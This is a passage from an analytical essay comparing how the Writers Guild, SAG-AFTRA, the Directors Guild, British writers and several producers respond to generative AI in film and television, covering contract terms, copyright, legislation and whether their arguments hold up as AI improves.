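Accounts of the new rule differ. The WGA's official summary applies it to licenses for produced films and shows as well as scripts, but the agreement refers only to literary material, and the summary states that the agreement controls. Readers could take a looser sentence on the guild's AI page to mean that writers will be paid. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described licensing as "slightly more onerous" for studios, which is closer to the text. The new rule does not require a company to get the guild's approval, give notice before it signs a license, or pay writers.

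WGA (2026) announced on April 24 that members had ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38% in favor. The vote is a poor guide to members' views of the AI terms, because the health fund was a key focus of the talks and the guild's announcement didn't list AI among the gains. According to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, the negotiators accepted a four-year term, instead of the usual three, to secure higher health contributions. The contract runs until May 1, 2030. Unless the companies agree to reopen it, the guild can't win guaranteed payment for AI training until the next negotiation.

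## How other Hollywood and union voices make the case

Keyser's remedy for AI is a union contract, which binds only the companies that sign it. Other people in film and television also worry about AI but see a different danger, and they want remedies ranging from new laws to an agreed way of working with the tools. Others think AI will do more good than harm.

| Voice | What is threatened | Who or what threatens it | Remedy |
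|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Keyser | Writers' jobs, pay and power | Studios and, in a different way, AI firms | A contract backed by a union |
| Greg Iwinski and Adam Conover, writers | Jobs and working conditions | Employers who will settle for bad scripts | The same contract |
| John August, screenwriter | Human authors and their distinctive voices | Studios and AI firms | The contract plus public policy |
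| SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union | Performers' likenesses and the work they bring in | Producers who copy or replace performers | Consent and pay |
| Directors Guild | Directors' duties and creative say | Producers who bypass the director | A person in the job, and consultation |
| Jack Thorne, British screenwriter | The writing profession and its copyrights | AI firms and a hesitant government | Government action |
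| Kathleen Kennedy's group | Human control of filmmaking | Careless adoption of AI | A shared vocabulary and human-led methods |
| Cary Woods, producer | Films that might never get made | Outright rejection of AI | Use of AI as a creative tool |

### Writers who say that AI writes badly

Greg Iwinski, a comedy writer who worked for Stephen Colbert and John Oliver, represented WGA East on the 2023 negotiating committee. That June he spoke about the strike on a panel at the ATX TV Festival in Austin. According to /Film's *Why The WGA Won't Budge On The Issue Of Robots Writing Screenplays*, Iwinski did not expect AI ever to write as well as human writers. He said the danger was "that our bosses don't care", and that executives with no interest in television would accept terrible output as long as it "keeps people from canceling the subscription". Keyser was not on the panel and never made Iwinski's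 prediction.

Iwinski also thought that executives were easily fooled by "vaporware", technology that its promoters advertise but may never deliver. Keyser's argument depends on AI being cheap and good enough to use, but a studio that believes a sales pitch could let its writers go before finding out whether the tool works.

Adam Conover, a comedian who also sat on the committee, shared Keyser's fears about employers and what writers stood to lose. In a 2023 interview quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *AI and Screenwriting*, he said he wasn't worried about the technology, but about companies using technology that was "not in fact very good" to "undermine our working conditions". The article gives the example of a cheap rewrite of an AI draft. Conover also judged the quality of AI's writing, which Keyser avoided doing.

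The early customers for Screenburn, a new AI screenwriting program, look rather like the employers Iwinski described. In *AI-AI-GO!*, a skeptical post on a screenwriting blog, Myers (2026) discusses a Deadline report that 600 writers and five microdrama studios had tried the program before its general release. Myers calls 600 a pittance beside the guild's 21,000 members, and says microdramas would naturally attract such a tool because they are formulaic, with a cliffhanger every two minutes. He means this as reassurance, but it also suggests that AI can start with buyers who ask little of a script. Screenburn's founders expect larger studios to follow.

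Julie Plec, co-creator of *The Vampire Diaries*, was also on the Austin panel. She argued for setting terms on AI early, an argument Keyser made only about streaming. She sympathized somewhat with executives who asked why they should set rules for something they didn't understand. But she recalled that in 2007, people had questioned what the writers were fighting for in new media. The writers won some terms, new media became streaming, and by 2023, she said, the streamers were still "getting our work for half price". Her example also shows that early terms can turn out to be too weak. Plec wanted the contract to say that "a human being needs to do our jobs", but the guild's 2023 terms didn't go that far.

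### August on human authors

John August took the guild's case to two federal agencies in 2023, with remarks that guild staff helped him prepare. He spoke first to the Copyright Office, on May 17, at a session where the studios' trade association also spoke. In his statement, which he published in *AI and Copyright* (2023), he warned much as Keyser did that employers could use AI to lower writers' pay and deny them credit, and that in the extreme case they might not need to hire writers at all.

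August said the companies gave only one reason for refusing the guild's proposal: the technology was new and they did not want to limit their future use of it. Iwinski gave the same account in Austin, and compared the companies to a man who explains his can of gasoline by saying he might need it. Both men were on the guild's side, but given that their accounts agree, the companies probably did want to keep the option open, though that does not mean they planned to replace anyone.

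August then said that copyright was created to protect authors, and that officials should "remember the human authors and not just the corporations who employ them". In Hollywood the author usually doesn't own the copyright, so stronger copyright protection may help only the studio.

In October, a week after the strike ended, August spoke to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition. Keyser had said that technology firms pose a different problem from the studios. August more bluntly called the firms' training of AI on writers' work "theft, not fair use", according to *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI* (2023). He complained that anyone could ask ChatGPT to write in a particular writer's style, and that authors were already finding AI-generated knock-offs of their books on Amazon. Because the guild had no contract with the AI firms, he wanted public policy to protect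 writers where bargaining could not.

Copyright is a poor remedy for part of this complaint. It protects what a writer has written but generally not the writer's style, so an imitation that copies no passages may be lawful. That may be why August also raised unfair competition, which one of the commissioners had suggested, and consumers' interest in knowing where a product comes from, giving organic eggs as an example. Since readers prefer human work, labels could help writers if viewers saw them before choosing what to watch.

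August told the commission that most artists have no union, and that it was best to think of writers and other artists as "tiny businesses" competing to sell their work. That description suits an agency concerned with markets, but it fits poorly with Keyser's case. A tiny business with a better copyright still has to sell it to a very large one, usually on the larger one's terms. American antitrust law also restricts price agreements among independent businesses but lets employees bargain together, as the writers did to win their AI terms.

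### Actors and directors

SAG-AFTRA represents 160,000 media professionals, according to the think tank Brookings. Brookings hosted the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, in November 2023, days after the actors' strike ended. The union's argument about AI begins with the performer's face and voice. A studio can scan an actor, or build a likeness from existing footage, and then use this "digital replica" in scenes the actor never played. The union says the performer must agree to this and be paid for it.

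The actors' 2023 contract treated the two kinds of replica differently. If a studio made a replica with the actor's participation during a job, it had to describe the intended use and get consent. If it then used the replica for new scenes in the same production, it had to pay the actor for the days those scenes would have taken in person. A studio that built a replica from existing material also needed consent, but the contract left the price to negotiation. The contract made exceptions for uses such as satire and some biographical works.

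Like the writers' rule on AI drafts, paying actors by the day lets the company use the technology but removes much of the saving on that person's pay. The actors start from a stronger position because the studio never owns an actor's face the way it comes to own a script.

Consent rules protect actors less when a computer-generated character resembles no identifiable actor, because there is nobody to ask. The 2023 contract called such a character a "synthetic performer". A producer who wanted to use one in place of a human actor had to notify the union and bargain over it, but the contract did not forbid the substitution. Actors faced this problem in 2025, when Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", was promoted. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was not an actor and had been built from the work of performers who had neither agreed nor been paid. This complaint is similar to the writers'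 complaint about AI training.

British actors have asked the government for similar protection. Judi Dench, Imelda Staunton and Kenneth Branagh were among those who urged the minister Lisa Nandy to act against "unauthorised and malicious" replicas, according to The Stage's *Judi Dench and Kenneth Branagh urge Lisa Nandy to act*. A law against such replicas could apply to people who make fake videos but are not bound by a union contract.

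The Directors Guild settled with the studios in June 2023 without a strike. Under its contract, generative AI is not a person, and a person must perform guild members' duties. Studios also had to consult the director before using generative AI in creative elements. On its face, the rule about duties comes closer than the writers' contract to what Plec wanted, because it concerns the job itself and not only the status of whoever does it. The consultation rule is weaker, because a studio can consult a director and then ignore the answer. Keyser's worry about numbers also remains, because a production can have a person in every required job and still use AI to manage with fewer people.

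The actors' and directors' 2023 contracts both ran until June 30, 2026, so their successors may differ on any of these points.

### Jack Thorne and the enclosure of writing

Jack Thorne, who wrote *Adolescence* and *His Dark Materials*, became president of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain in 2025. STV News' *Adolescence writer Jack Thorne warns of ‘people coming after our copyright’* reported that he already considered the landscape for writers "brutal". In September 2026 he gave a speech called "Authorship in the Age of AI" at London's Southbank Centre. He said writers were facing "our moment of enclosure" and had to fight the destruction of their profession, according to the guild's report, *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure* (Woodley, 2026).

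Enclosure was the long process by which English landowners, often with Parliament's approval, fenced off land where villagers had grazed animals and gathered fuel. Villagers generally did not own the land but had customary rights in it, and many lost part of their living when they lost those rights. The image fits American screenwriters well, since they too depend on rights in something that belongs to someone else. It is more awkward for the British guild, because enclosure turned shared land into private property and the guild wants to defend a form of private property. Critics of copyright have also used the image to describe how copyright closes off a shared culture.

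Thorne differs from Keyser most clearly in looking to the government to act. He mocked a government "staring at AI with eyes wider than Bugs Bunny". The Writers' Guild of Great Britain's *Writers and AI* says that he called on the new prime minister to act urgently and warned that the government's choices would shape the next century for every writer in the country. The guild is also petitioning for a law requiring AI firms to disclose their training data. Such a law would help writers find out whether a firm had used their work, which they need to know before they can object or ask for money.

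Southbank Centre advertised the talk, in a notice titled *Jack Thorne*, as showing "why we all have to care more about copyright". That emphasis makes more sense in Britain than in Hollywood. Under British law a freelance writer is normally the first owner of a script's copyright, though a contract may transfer it, so stronger copyright gives the writer something to bargain with.

The guild has already had some success with this approach. The government had favored a copyright exception that would let AI firms train on protected work unless its owner opted out. It retreated in March 2026, and the guild's general secretary, Ellie Peers, called the change "a win for collective action", according to Advanced Television's *WGGB welcomes government report on copyright, AI* (2026). Keyser would recognize how the British writers organized and made it damaging to refuse them, though they put this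 pressure on politicians instead of employers.

### Filmmakers who want to use AI

eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Hollywood was forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using the technology more openly, while insisting that the creative process would remain untouched. The following month, a private group of filmmakers, executives and technologists proposed a way to check this claim.

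Kathleen Kennedy, who ran Lucasfilm until January 2026, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, had been convening the group since 2023. Rushfield (2026) describes its meetings in *First Look*, having attended them on condition that they stay off the record. The participants included Oscar-winning filmmakers, well-known actors and senior studio executives, and an August event drew 120 people. They wanted AI to enter filmmaking "intentionally, not accidentally".

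The group first complains that the word "AI" can mean a familiar post-production tool or a machine-generated performance that replaces an actor. In its framework, the group separates such uses and uses the term "Human Generative Workflows" for those in which an artist keeps detailed creative control over what the technology generates. Magpie describes the document as a discussion paper and a starting point.

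Keyser and the group both want people to make the creative decisions. The group sees the danger as confusion and drift, while Keyser sees it as a conflict of interest between writers and the companies that pay them. Defining terms can clear up confusion, but a studio that understands them perfectly may still prefer the cheaper method. Companies could drop a voluntary framework as easily as they dropped the custom of hiring full writing staffs.

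The framework is also more about who controls the work than how many people share it. A showrunner who directs an AI system line by line, with no writing staff, could keep the kind of control the group describes, but Keyser would count the missing staff as a loss.

The producer Cary Woods, whose films include *Kids*, is more enthusiastic. Woods (2026), in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, calls AI "another tool" and asks what it could put on screen that was impossible before. Woods points to Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon's last interview, which combines archival material with AI-generated video. Woods also argues that sound, digital cameras and computer effects never removed the need for creative vision. Woods accepts that artists have legitimate concerns about ownership, pay and consent, but does not think rejecting AI is the answer.

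Keyser could agree with nearly all of that, because the writers' contract lets writers use AI with the company's permission. But Woods is describing what may happen to films, while Keyser is concerned with what may happen to the people who make them for a living. When sound arrived, creative vision survived in film, but thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their work.

Some committed users of AI still want limits on it. The director Eliza McNitt told an industry conference in October 2026 that AI tools let her "communicate so much more clearly" with her crew (Loving, 2026, *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*). The article's headline also quotes a call to "unplug Tilly Norwood". These filmmakers seem comfortable with AI that helps a director but much less comfortable with AI that stands in for a performer, which is roughly the distinction the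 Kennedy group draws.

### Which arguments last as AI improves

Iwinski's forecast about quality has proved less accurate than his opinion of employers. Short literary excerpts written by fine-tuned models have already won over expert readers. Apparently AI-generated stories have won literary prizes, according to Prospect's *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author*. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible*, describes going to an AI film festival expecting "slop" and being surprised by how much humanity was on the screen. People made those films with AI's help, so they are weak evidence of what a model can write alone, and none of these examples shows that a model can write a good season of television.

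Iwinski and Conover's conclusion does not depend on their claim that AI writes badly, since an employer who would replace writers with a bad tool would presumably do it sooner with a good one. Without that claim, their argument is close to Keyser's. The guild's own magazine, Written By, has also come to describe the threat this way, reporting that studios seek "speed-ups", in which fewer writers do more work.

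But the writers would lose viewers as an ally. As long as AI writes badly, both groups want to protect the quality of shows, and the guild can present its fight as a defense of good television. If AI comes to write well, viewers may be happy with cheaper shows, and writers will have to ask for support for their own sake.

Keyser's argument about pay still holds if AI models improve, but writers may lose the bargaining power it depends on, because usable machine-written scripts would help a studio withstand a strike. By the guild's next negotiation, the models will probably be much stronger than those of 2026.

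As AI improves, more convincing replicas make a star's consent more valuable, but more convincing synthetic performers give studios a way to do without it. The objection to unlicensed training doesn't depend on the quality of the output, because taking someone's work is no more acceptable when the result is good. A license would answer that objection, but a model trained with everyone's permission could replace just as many writers.

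Legislation has one clear advantage over Keyser's remedy because it can cover people who have no union. Only about 10% of American workers, and 6% of those in the private sector, belong to one, according to Queen Mary University of London. The British guild also represents poets, playwrights and novelists, many of whom have no single employer to strike against and would gain very little from a better bargain with the studios.
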